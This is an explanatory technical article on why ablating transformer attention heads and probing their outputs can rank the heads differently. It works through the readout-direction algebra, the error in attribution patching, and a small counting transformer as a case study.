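# Why ablating attention heads and probing their outputs can disagree about which heads matter

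## What do ablation and probing each ask of an attention head?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. Two kinds of component update these vectors. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately, while attention heads carry information from one position to another. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a head can carry forward the fact that "keys" is plural, so that the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. Even small models have many heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs in the open models they studied, most of them heads.

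To understand how a model does a task, researchers need to know which heads matter for it. They can use ablation, which means removing a head, running the model again and measuring how much worse it does. They can also use probing, which means leaving the model unchanged, recording the head's output on many inputs, and training a small classifier to predict some property of the input from that output. Researchers can rank the heads by their scores from either method, but the two rankings can differ widely. A head can rank near the top in probing and near the bottom in ablation.

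### From attention weights to the answer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote the computation in a form that keeps each head separate, and later work has largely adopted it. Let $x_i$ be the model's running vector at position $i$ when it reaches the head's layer. The head first works out how much weight position $i$ should give to each position $j$:

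$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that the head learned in training, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the head's internal vectors, often 64 or 128. The softmax turns the raw match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These are the attention weights. They settle where information comes from, but not what the head moves. For that the head has another matrix, $W_V$, which turns each position's vector into a value vector:

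$$v_j = W_V x_j$$

The head output is the average of the value vectors, with the attention weights as the weighting:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call $o_i$ the "result vector" and keep the word "output" for what comes one step later, so it pays to check which vector a paper means. That later step is the output projection, the matrix that maps the outputs of all the heads in a layer back to the size of the running vector. The usual textbook description stacks the head outputs on top of each other and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one per head, gives exactly the same result:

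$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} o_i^1 \\ o_i^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, o_i^h$$

So each head $h$ has its own slice $W_O^h$ of the output projection, and a layer's attention is a plain sum over heads. This is what makes "removing one head" a clean operation: it changes one term of a sum. The layer then adds the sum to the running vector,

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h W_O^h\, o_i^h$$

and the MLP, where the model has one, adds a vector of its own. The running vector is called the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, its final state is the starting embedding of the token plus everything that every head and MLP has added along the way.

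A last matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, turns the final residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U\, x_i^{\text{final}}$$

When a task comes down to two candidate answers $a$ and $b$, the number to watch is the logit difference $z_a - z_b$. With $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the rows of $W_U$ that belong to the two answers, the part of the difference that comes straight from head $h$ is

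$$(u_a - u_b)\cdot W_O^h\, o_i^h$$

For example, suppose a head with $d_{\text{head}} = 2$ puts weight 0.8 on "keys", with value vector $(2, 0)$, and 0.2 on "cabinet", with value vector $(0, 1)$. Its output is $(1.6, 0.2)$. Suppose also that $(W_O^h)^\top(u_a - u_b)$, the readout direction along which a change in the head output moves the logit difference, is $(1, -1)$ for "are" over "is". The head then adds $1.6 - 0.2 = 1.4$ to the logit difference in favour of "are". This calculation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream in real models. It also leaves out later heads and MLPs, which can use what this head added, so the head's direct contribution may differ from its whole effect.

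### Removing a head

To ablate a head is to put something else in place of its output, let the rest of the model run as usual, and compare the result with the intact model. There are three common choices of replacement:

- Zero ablation sets the head output to a vector of zeros: $o_i^h \leftarrow 0$.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset: $o_i^h \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{x'}[\,o_i^h(x')\,]$.
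- Resample ablation sets it to whatever the head produced on some other input $x'$, drawn at random: $o_i^h \leftarrow o_i^h(x')$.

All three cut the link between the head's output and the current input, but the details vary between papers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes the mean over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position, and does not apply zero ablation to the first position, where the output is the same for every input. It also adds optimal ablation, which replaces the output with a constant found by optimisation. The choice of replacement value can change whether a head appears to matter. Zero may be a value that the head never produces, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as the more "aggressive" method because it can push later components into states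 they do not normally enter, even when the head itself is irrelevant to the task.

Ablations also differ in how much of the model they leave standing, and this matters at least as much. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave each head a switch $\xi_h$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\sum_h \xi_h\, W_O^h\, o_i^h$$

Leave-one-out ablation turns off one head and leaves the others on. Keep-only ablation turns off every head except one, or except a small group. If $M(S)$ is the model's performance with only the heads in $S$ turned on, leave-one-out ablation measures the drop $M(\text{all}) - M(\text{all except } h)$, while keep-only ablation of a single head measures $M(\{h\})$. A large drop means that the model's performance depends on the head, and a high keep-only score means that the head is enough, given whatever else the experimenter left in place.

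Ablation and probing measure different things, and a simple example shows how widely their results can differ. Suppose three heads each add 3 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, everything else in the model adds a constant $c$, and the model is right when the total is positive.

| Constant $c$ | All three heads | One head removed | One head kept | Verdict on each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
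| −1 | 8 (right) | 5 (right) | 2 (right) | enough, not needed |
| −4 | 5 (right) | 2 (right) | −1 (wrong) | neither enough nor needed |
| −7 | 2 (right) | −1 (wrong) | −4 (wrong) | needed, not enough |

The heads do the same thing in every row and only their surroundings differ, so the ablation and probing scores both depend on more than the head itself.

Papers nevertheless use the word "ablation" both for removing a head and for removing all the others. Michel and colleagues have one section on "Ablating One Head" and another on "Ablating All Heads but One". Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, score a group of heads by the model's accuracy when all heads outside the group "are ablated", which is a keep-only test. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise examines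 a head with all the others ablated. A reader who sees that a head "scored 50% under ablation" therefore has to find out whether that head was removed or kept.

The more careful terms are necessity and sufficiency. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In practice, both are matters of degree. Li and Subramani also correct for the harm done by removing almost any set of components. To calculate their necessity score, they take the accuracy after removing a random set of the same size and make-up, subtract the accuracy after removing the chosen set, and divide the difference by the accuracy of the intact model. Most work on heads has measured necessity, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng,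 2026) lists the shortage of sufficiency tests among the field's limitations.

Michel and colleagues did much to establish the practice of removing heads one at a time. They took a trained English-to-French translation model and zeroed each of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the half of the model that processes the source sentence) in turn. Only 8 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. They concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualifier matters because each head was removed while all the others stayed in place.

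They then kept a single head in one layer at a time, leaving the other layers untouched. In BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the best head left accuracy within one percentage point of the original in every layer. In the translation model, keeping only the best head in the last layer linking the encoder to the decoder lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by more than 13 points from a starting score of 36. These heads had been chosen on the same data used for scoring, so they repeated the test with heads chosen on separate data. In all of BERT's layers and half of the translation model's, keeping one head still caused no significant change in performance. Michel (2020), in a plain-language account also titled *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, calls some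 such heads "sufficient", but they are sufficient only within their layer, with every other layer intact, which is a much weaker property than being able to do the task alone.

Michel and colleagues also removed heads from all layers together. They ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to each head's switch, $I_h = \mathbb{E}\,|\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \xi_h|$, and pruned the lowest-ranked first. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT with no noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. So a model that can lose nearly any single head may still fail if it loses nearly all of them.

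### Probing a head

Probing leaves the model as it is. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the set-up formally: a model $f$ turns an input $x$ into internal representations, and a separate classifier $g$ learns to predict some property $z$ of the input from one of them. For an attention head, the representation is the head output $o^h$, usually at the position where the model has to give its answer, and $z$ is a label such as "the subject is plural". A linear probe is the simplest useful classifier. It computes a single score,

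$$s = w\cdot o^h + b$$

and predicts one class when $s$ is positive and the other when it is negative. The researcher chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit labelled examples, with logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, for example. The model's own weights play no part in that choice.

Zsámboki and colleagues fit their probe on the head output $o^h$, before the output projection. A linear probe there can find anything that one placed after the head's slice of the projection, $W_O^h$, could find. With weights $w'$, the later probe would compute $w'\cdot(W_O^h o^h) = ((W_O^h)^\top w')\cdot o^h$, which is also a linear probe on $o^h$. In the residual stream, the contributions of all the heads are already mixed together, so a good result there would be little evidence about any one head.

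A probe with enough free weights can memorise its training examples, so decodability is defined as how well the probe does on held-out data, examples that weren't used to fit it. The simplest measure is held-out accuracy, the share of these examples that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy means little without the class balance, because guessing gives 50% when two classes are equally common, while always naming the more common class gives 90% on a 90–10 split.

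The other common measure is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive examples classified as positive against the share of negative examples classified as positive, at each cut-off between the classes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

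AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. Suppose two plural sentences score 5 and 6 and two singular ones score 3 and 4. With a cut-off at zero, all four count as plural and accuracy is 50%, but AUC is 1 because both plural sentences outscore both singular ones. A probe fits its own $b$, so it can move the cut-off to 4.5 and reach 100% accuracy. Zsámboki and colleagues compute AUC without a probe, directly on what a head adds to an answer's logit, using the model's learned weights.

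Probing is somewhat older than head ablation. Belinkov traces it to work in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier language systems assigned to words, to see which grammatical and semantic properties they held. Others soon applied the idea to the hidden states of translation models, to sentence embeddings and to image models. Researchers turned to probes because these vectors were opaque and performance on a final task revealed little about what they contained. But they fit the probe after the model's training is over and set aside the task the model was trained for. Probe performance by itself shows only a correlation between a representation and a label, but Belinkov points out that early work largely assumed the model uses the information the probe finds.

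### The four combinations

Putting leave-one-out ablation and linear probing side by side gives every head one of four profiles for a given task and label.

| | Removing the head does damage | Removing the head changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Label decodable from the head output** | The head seems to carry the information, and the model seems to rely on it. | The head seems to carry the information, but the model seems not to need the head. |
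| **Label not decodable from the head output** | The model seems to need the head for something other than this label. | The head seems to have no part in the task. |

Both scores are continuous, so a head's cell depends on the thresholds chosen for "damage" and "decodable". "Not decodable" means only that a linear probe failed; the label may still be present in a form that no single weighted sum can pick out. The columns show only whether a head is necessary. A keep-only test would need a third dimension, because a head in either column may or may not be able to support the right answer without the other heads.

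## How can a head separate the classes while the model ignores it?

Removing a head can leave the answer unchanged even when a probe on its output separates the two classes perfectly. The reason is easiest to see in a model's last attention layer. If no MLP follows this layer, and we ignore the final layer normalisation for now, the head affects the answer only through the output projection and the unembedding.

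### From the head output to the logit difference

For a single head the index $h$ can go, so let $o$ be its output at the position where the model answers. With $r = W_O^\top (u_a - u_b)$ for the readout direction, the head adds $r\cdot o$ to the logit difference between answers $a$ and $b$. The readout direction comes from the model's weights alone, so it is the same for every input. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), which studies how language models handle conflicting instructions, computes a direction like this for each head (using one answer token instead of a pair) and takes its dot product with each value vector. This works because the head output is a weighted average of value vectors:

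$$r\cdot o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(r\cdot v_j)$$

The head's contribution is therefore a weighted average of one number per source token. In the "keys to the cabinet" example, the numbers are 2 for "keys" and −1 for "cabinet". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same split, also without layer normalisation, to trace a logit back to individual tokens in the prompt.

Now let $s$ be the label of the input: $+1$ when $a$ is the right answer and $-1$ when $b$ is. Let $\mu$ be the midpoint between the head's average outputs for the two classes, and $\Delta\mu$ the difference between those averages. Then

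$$o = \mu + \tfrac{s}{2}\,\Delta\mu + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is everything else that varies from input to input. Taking the dot product with $r$ gives

$$r\cdot o = r\cdot\mu + \tfrac{s}{2}\, r\cdot\Delta\mu + r\cdot\varepsilon$$

The constant part, $r\cdot\mu$, pushes towards the same answer on every input. The class-dependent part, $\tfrac{s}{2}\, r\cdot\Delta\mu$, pushes towards the right answer if $r\cdot\Delta\mu$ is positive. The last term is noise with respect to this label.

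### What the best probe can achieve

A probe also takes a dot product with the head output, but it uses a direction $w$ of its own. Suppose the two classes are equally common and each has normally distributed (Gaussian) outputs with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the entries of $o$ vary and how they vary together. Along $w$, the class averages lie $|w\cdot\Delta\mu|$ apart, and each class has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. The separation in units of that spread is

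$$d(w) = \frac{|w\cdot\Delta\mu|}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

With the cut-off halfway between the averages, the probe is right with probability $\Phi(d(w)/2)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$. The direction $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ makes $d(w)$ as large as possible. The best accuracy is then

$$\Phi(\delta/2), \qquad \delta^2 = \Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

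*Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (Fang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) states the same result as an error rate of $\Phi(-\delta/2)$. A separation of $\delta = 2$ gives 84% accuracy and $\delta = 4$ gives 98%.

The formula does not contain $r$. Setting the head's slice of the output projection to zero would cut the head off from the rest of the model, but the best probe's score would not change.

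The formula also does not depend on the scale of the head's output. Multiplying the output by any number $c \neq 0$ turns $\Delta\mu$ into $c\,\Delta\mu$ and $\Sigma$ into $c^2\Sigma$, so $c$ cancels in $\delta^2$. The head's contribution to the logit difference, however, is multiplied by $c$. In practice, a probe that penalises large weights can score worse on very small outputs, but researchers often rescale a probe's inputs first, which removes this effect.

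Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) make the same point in *COMPASS* about steering, which means adding a vector to a head's output to change the model's behaviour. They wanted to steer models towards correct answers to mathematics problems. An older method chooses the heads whose outputs best separate the problems a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Using this method on Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 40.8% to 23.6%. Steering can push a head's output outside its normal range, so this result isn't a substitute for ablation, but it shows that heads with good probe scores can be poor places to intervene.

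The readout direction is still one of the directions a probe could pick, so $d(r)$ can't exceed $\delta$. If the best linear probe can't separate the classes, then $r\cdot o$ by itself can't either, whatever the cut-off.

A probe can be much more accurate than the model's own readout of a head. Suppose a head output has 128 entries that vary independently, and in each the class averages lie 0.4 standard deviations apart. A probe can combine the evidence from all the entries, which gives $\delta = 0.4\sqrt{128} \approx 4.5$ and an accuracy of almost 99%. A readout direction that picks up only one entry gets 58%, even with the best cut-off. A direction chosen at random would typically do about as badly.

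Ablation can also rank a head high when probing ranks it low. Suppose one head contributes $s + n$, where $n$ is $+3$ or $-3$ at random, and another contributes $-n$. The total is $s$, so the model is always right. A probe on the second head is at chance because $n$ is unrelated to the label. But removing that head leaves $s + n$, whose sign depends only on $n$, so accuracy falls to 50%. The second head matters because it cancels the noise from the first, which a probe for the label can't detect.

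### Three ways for a separation to go unused

How well the readout itself separates the classes depends on three numbers. Let $m = \tfrac12\, r\cdot\Delta\mu$ be the class-dependent push and $\sigma_r = \sqrt{r^\top\Sigma r}$ the noise along $r$. Let $k$ be the sum of all constant pushes, including $r\cdot\mu$ and anything that stays the same when only this head remains. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, the general formula that Fang and colleagues give for any linear rule becomes

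$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+k}{\sigma_r}\right) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-k}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

This is the keep-only accuracy of a last-layer head when nothing else that varies is left in the model.

The separation may be perpendicular to $r$. Then $m = 0$ and the accuracy is exactly 50%, however large $\Delta\mu$ is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls a direction "causally disconnected" if it distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on any later part of the model. Its main examples are in MLPs, where the matrix after the hidden layer maps many directions to zero. A head's slice of the output projection maps 64 or 128 numbers to a much longer vector, so it need not map any direction to zero. The head's separation may well reach the residual stream and change the scores of other tokens without affecting the choice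 between $a$ and $b$.

Large angles are common in trained models. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured the angle between the readout direction and the average difference between two classes of input, in the residual stream just before the final normalisation and unembedding. Across thirteen models and many tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle was 79.7°. At that angle, only about 18% of the difference's length lies along the readout direction. This is still closer alignment than chance, since random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are usually within a few degrees of 90°. The measurement covers the whole residual stream, not single heads. But if most of the class difference is off the readout direction even in the final residual stream, there is little reason to expect a close match in each head.

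*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar gap with features, which are learned units finer-grained than heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that only the probe depended on never changed the model's top prediction, while removing those that only the logits depended on changed it every time. Because the study chose the two sets not to overlap, these results show that such sets exist, but not how common they are.

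The separation can also be too small. A head that contributes $0.02\,s$ without noise has a perfect probe score and would give the right answer every time by itself. But if the other heads and MLPs move the logit difference by several units from one input to the next, its 0.02 will almost never change the answer. Dutta and colleagues account for this in their head score. They take the direction between the class averages, scale it by the spread of the head's outputs along it, and pass the result through the output projection and the unembedding. So a well-separated head gets a low score if its outputs are tiny or its separation points the wrong way.

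The last possibility is that the constant part $k$ is much larger than $m$ and $\sigma_r$. The head's contribution then has the same sign on every input, and the accuracy formula again gives 50%. Most heads in the small counting transformer that Zsámboki and colleagues trained are biased towards one answer in this way. Calling such a head "ignored" is a little misleading, because if other heads supply an opposite constant, the class-dependent part can still decide the answer in the intact model.

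AUC can help to tell these cases apart when it is computed on $r\cdot o$ rather than on a probe's score. It equals $\Phi(\sqrt2\,m/\sigma_r)$, so a separation at right angles to $r$ gives an AUC of 0.5. But AUC doesn't depend on the constant or the overall scale, so a head with a large bias or a tiny contribution can still have a perfect AUC.

### A worked example with three heads

For example, a model could have three last-layer heads and no noise. It answers $a$ when the total is positive and $b$ otherwise, and the two classes are equally common.

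| | Output | Readout direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | $(s, 3)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $s + 3$ |
| Head 2 | $(s, -3)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $s - 3$ |
| Head 3 | $(s, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $0$ |

The total is $2s$, so the model is always right. Its margin, the logit difference in favour of the right answer, is 2 on every input. The next table shows the results of each test. Where there are two margins, the first is for $s = +1$ and the second for $s = -1$.

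| | Probe accuracy | Accuracy with only this head kept | Accuracy with this head zeroed | Margin with this head zeroed | Accuracy with this head mean-ablated | Margin with this head mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | −2, 4 | 100% | 1, 1 |
| Head 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 4, −2 | 100% | 1, 1 |
| Head 3 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 2, 2 | 100% | 2, 2 |

Every head has the label in its first entry, so the probe scores 100% on all three. Keeping one head and zeroing the others gives 50% accuracy each time. Head 1 alone always gives a positive total, head 2 alone always gives a negative one, and head 3 alone always gives zero, which the model treats as $b$. The 50% scores make heads 1 and 2 look as useless as head 3.

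Zeroing one head at a time gives different results. Without head 1, the total is $s - 3$, which is always negative, so the model always answers $b$ and is right half the time. Zeroing head 2 makes the model always give the other answer, which is also right half the time, and zeroing head 3 changes nothing.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output. Replacing head 1's output by its average, $(0, 3)$, leaves a total of $3 + (s - 3) = s$. The model is still always right, but its margin has halved. Judged by accuracy alone, none of the three heads matters, but the margin shows that heads 1 and 2 each supply half of the evidence and head 3 supplies none.

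Replacing the removed heads with their average outputs also changes the keep-only results. Head 1 alone then gives $s + 3 - 3 = s$, which is right every time, and so does head 2. Head 3 stays at 50%. The low keep-only scores for heads 1 and 2 in the table therefore come entirely from removing the other head's constant, which normally cancels the kept head's constant.

How the constant is divided between the heads is partly arbitrary. Adding 100 to the second entry of head 1 and subtracting 100 from that of head 2 would not change any of the intact model's answers. A head can easily acquire such an offset. Its attention weights add up to 1, so adding the same vector to all of its value vectors adds that vector to its output, wherever it attends. With larger offsets, zeroing one of these heads would change the logits enormously, even though the intact model still tells the classes apart in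 the same way.

The average margin is less sensitive to this. Zeroing head 1 gives margins of −2 and 4, which average to 1, the same as under mean ablation. The two averages always match for a last-layer head if the classes are equally common and layer normalisation is left out. The constant that replaces the head's output raises one class's margins by as much as it lowers the other's, so the average margin falls by $\tfrac12\, r\cdot\Delta\mu$ under both replacements. Accuracy can still differ between them, because it depends on whether individual totals cross zero.

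### Heads in earlier layers

Most heads have layers after them, and later heads and MLPs can use their contributions. A separation at right angles to $r$ may therefore still affect the answer, because a later component can convert it into a difference along a readout direction. For these heads, no single direction captures the effect on the answer for every input.

There is a local version, however. For one input, let $F(o)$ be the logit difference when the head's output is $o$ and the model recomputes everything that follows. The gradient $g = \nabla F(o)$ shows how the logit difference responds to a very small change in the head output. For a replacement $o'$, it gives the estimate

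$$F(o') - F(o) \approx g\cdot(o' - o)$$

For the two most common replacements, this becomes

$$\text{zero ablation: } -g\cdot o \qquad\qquad \text{mean ablation: } -g\cdot(o - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is now the head's average over the dataset, which is the midpoint from before if the classes are equally common. The two estimates differ by $g\cdot\mu$, the local counterpart of the constant part. In the three-head example, $g = r$ and the estimates are exact: zeroing head 1 changes the total by $-(s+3)$, while mean-ablating it changes the total by $-s$.

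Averaging these changes over a dataset can hide a head's effect. Mean-ablating head 1 lowers the total by 1 on half the inputs and raises it by 1 on the other half, so the average change is zero even though the margin halves. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the change in favour of the right answer or by taking absolute values before averaging. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) take absolute values in *AtP*.

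The final layer normalisation changes the gradient even for last-layer heads. In its simplest form it divides the residual stream $x$ by its length $\lVert x\rVert$, up to a fixed factor. With $u = u_a - u_b$ and $\hat{x} = x/\lVert x\rVert$, the gradient is then proportional to

$$W_O^\top\,\frac{u - (u\cdot\hat{x})\,\hat{x}}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

The same head output therefore has less effect when the residual stream is long, and any part of the output parallel to the residual stream has no effect to first order. But dividing by a positive number can't change which of two answers has the higher score, so in this simple form the final normalisation can change the margins in the three-head example but not the accuracies.

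Some methods skip the gradient and treat every head as if it were in the last layer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) chooses heads by their direct contribution to the answer's logit. It derives that, to first order and ignoring later layers, the damage from ablating a head should be proportional to this contribution. Dutta and colleagues found that their similar score ranked heads reliably within a layer but not across layers at different depths, because it leaves out what later layers do to a head's contribution. They therefore choose a band of layers before ranking the heads in it.

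### When the gradient estimate fails

The gradient estimate, called attribution patching, is popular because it takes little compute. Exact ablation needs a separate run of the model for every head. For each pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues use two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of replacing each component's activation on one prompt with its value on the other. The estimate assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly, but ablation is often a large change, and the true response may be nonlinear.

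If $v = o' - o$ is the change in the head output, the leading error is $\tfrac12 v^\top H v$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this curvature depends on the whole network downstream of the patch. It was between 2 and 66 times as large as the curvature of the nearest activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. So a researcher can't tell whether the estimate is reliable by looking only at the next component.

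Gradient estimates of an ablation's effect can fail badly when attention is saturated. Suppose a later head chooses between two tokens and puts weight $\sigma(q) = 1/(1+e^{-q})$ on the first, with $q = 10$. The weight is almost 1, and the curve is nearly flat there. If an ablation lowers $q$ to 0, the weight falls to one half, but the gradient at $q = 10$ predicts a fall of less than 0.0005, about a thousand times too small. Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind, especially for the queries and keys that feed straight into the softmax.

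They also describe a failure that occurs when effects cancel out. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later components, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true effect. The gradient is also computed with the head in place, so it can easily miss a backup head that becomes active only once the first one is removed.

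How much this matters depends on how much computation follows the patched activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole residual stream just before the final normalisation and unembedding, where little computation is left. With the gradient taken halfway between the old and new states, the first-order estimate was typically within 4% of the true effect in every model they checked. Taking the gradient at the original state, as attribution patching does, roughly doubled the error. They left out Gemma-2-9B, which soft-caps its final logits and was harder to approximate.

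Results from deeper inside models are much less consistent. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is not distinguishable from zero.

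Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total attribution patching error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task. They used this to correct estimates for attention heads in two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Measuring some heads exactly on a few prompts let them cut the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. But on a task about working out which of two people a sentence refers to, the same correction increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B.

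Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a first filter and then measure the highest-ranked components exactly. This catches heads whose effects the gradient overestimates. A head whose effect it badly underestimates may never be measured, so the researchers also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound how large any missed effect could be.

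## What happened in a small transformer trained to count?

The transformer that Zsámboki and colleagues trained to count has one attention layer and no MLP, so every head is a last-layer head and the algebra of readout directions and constant offsets applies almost exactly. About half the heads separated the two classes nearly perfectly, but almost none could give the right answer as the only head kept.

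### The task and the model

Each input is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. The 2s are noise. The model has to write 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, including for ties. It then has to write an end token.

For each string, the researchers drew the numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s separately at random and shuffled the tokens. The test strings contained more 0s and more 1s than any training string.

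| | Strings | Number of 0s, and of 1s | Number of 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,000 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Validation | 1,500 | 101 to 150 | 0 to 150 |
| Test | 1,500 | 151 to 200 | 0 to 200 |

The two classes are also more alike in the longer strings. Let $f = n_1/(n_0+n_1)$ be the share of 1s among the 0s and 1s. In training, $f can be anything from 0 to 1, but in the test set it always lies between 0.43 and 0.57. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, analysed the same task without the noise tokens. In a string of odd length $n$, the decision boundary must fall between $(n-1)/2$ and $(n+1)/2$ ones, and this gap narrows as a share of the string as $n$ grows. A small constant error that is harmless on short strings can therefore cause wrong answers on long ones.

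Zsámboki and colleagues used 16 heads and embeddings of size 32 in most experiments, because models of this size almost always reached near-perfect test accuracy. Each head's output therefore has only two entries and can be plotted as a point in a plane. The model has no positional encoding, so the order of the tokens before the equals sign makes no difference.

### Three scores for the same heads

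At the equals sign, the logit for token $t$ is a plain sum over the heads:

$$z_t = \sum_i w_{i,t}\cdot o^i + b_t$$

Here $o^i$ is the output of head $i$, $w_{i,t}$ combines its slice of the output projection with the unembedding, and $b_t$ is a constant that the model learned for each token. The formula leaves out the embedding of the equals sign, which is the same for every string and which the researchers found to have a negligible effect. The logit difference is then

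$$z_4 - z_5 = \sum_i (w_{i,4}-w_{i,5})\cdot o^i + (b_4-b_5)$$

so the readout direction of head $i$ is $r_i = w_{i,4}-w_{i,5}$. The published formula has the two weights the wrong way round and omits $b_4-b_5$. The paper also swaps the meanings of 4 and 5 when it describes a hand-built solution. This may be a leftover from Fraknói (2024), in *Solving Mathematical Problems with Transformers*, a master's thesis by one of the co-authors in which 5 stands for more 1s. The slips don't affect the scores below, which come from the logits themselves or from a separately fitted probe.

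Zsámboki and colleagues scored single heads and groups of heads in three ways:

- Separation accuracy is the accuracy of a linear probe. They fitted a linear support vector machine to the head outputs on the training strings and scored it on the test strings.
- Learned accuracy is the model's own accuracy under keep-only ablation. They set all other heads to zero but kept the constants $b_t$.
- The AUC score measures how well the group's contribution to a single logit orders the test strings. They computed it for $z_4$ and for $z_5$ and kept the higher value.

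About half the heads had a separation accuracy above 98%. Another 40% or so were close to chance, and the rest were in between. But all but one head had a learned accuracy of 50%, and only two pairs exceeded 80%. AUC scores lay between the separation and learned accuracies.

The gap remained when the researchers scored every possible group of heads. Groups of three or four typically separated the classes almost perfectly, but high learned accuracy required most of the heads, and perfect learned accuracy required all 16. The small groups may not need to pool information across heads, because a single head that separates the classes well could be enough. If eight of the 16 heads do so, a random group of three contains at least one of them 90% of the time, and a random group of four 96% of the time.

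Self-repair can't explain the gap between the ablation and probing results, because no component after the heads could compensate for a removed head. Setting a head to zero only removes its terms from each logit.

The learned accuracies are probably less precise than they look. About 2% of test strings are ties, so always answering 5 should score 51% and always answering 4 should score 49%. Many of the weak heads have exactly these separation accuracies. But the appendix charts of learned accuracy, which cover three random initialisations, show 50% instead, and every value is a multiple of 1/16. The chart titles include "16 lines", which suggests that each accuracy comes from only 16 test strings. A score of 94% would then mean 15 right answers out of 16.

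### What makes a head separate the classes

Zsámboki and colleagues traced separation accuracy to how a head divides its attention at the equals sign. They describe each head by two ratios. $w_{01}$ is the ratio of the attention on a single 0 to the attention on a single 1, and $w_{02}$ is the same ratio for a 0 and a 2. Once a head is trained, both ratios are the same for every string. Successful heads generally had $w_{01}$ close to 1 and $w_{02}$ above 10, so they attended about equally to 0s and 1s and mostly ignored 2s. The table shows five heads from one model.

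| Head | $w_{01}$ | $w_{02}$ | Separation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 29 | 99% |
| 11 | 1.26 | 1,476 | 98% |
| 3 | 6.32 | 0.72 | 96% |
| 2 | 70 | 0.51 | 53% |
| 1 | 4,898 | 4,113 | 51% |

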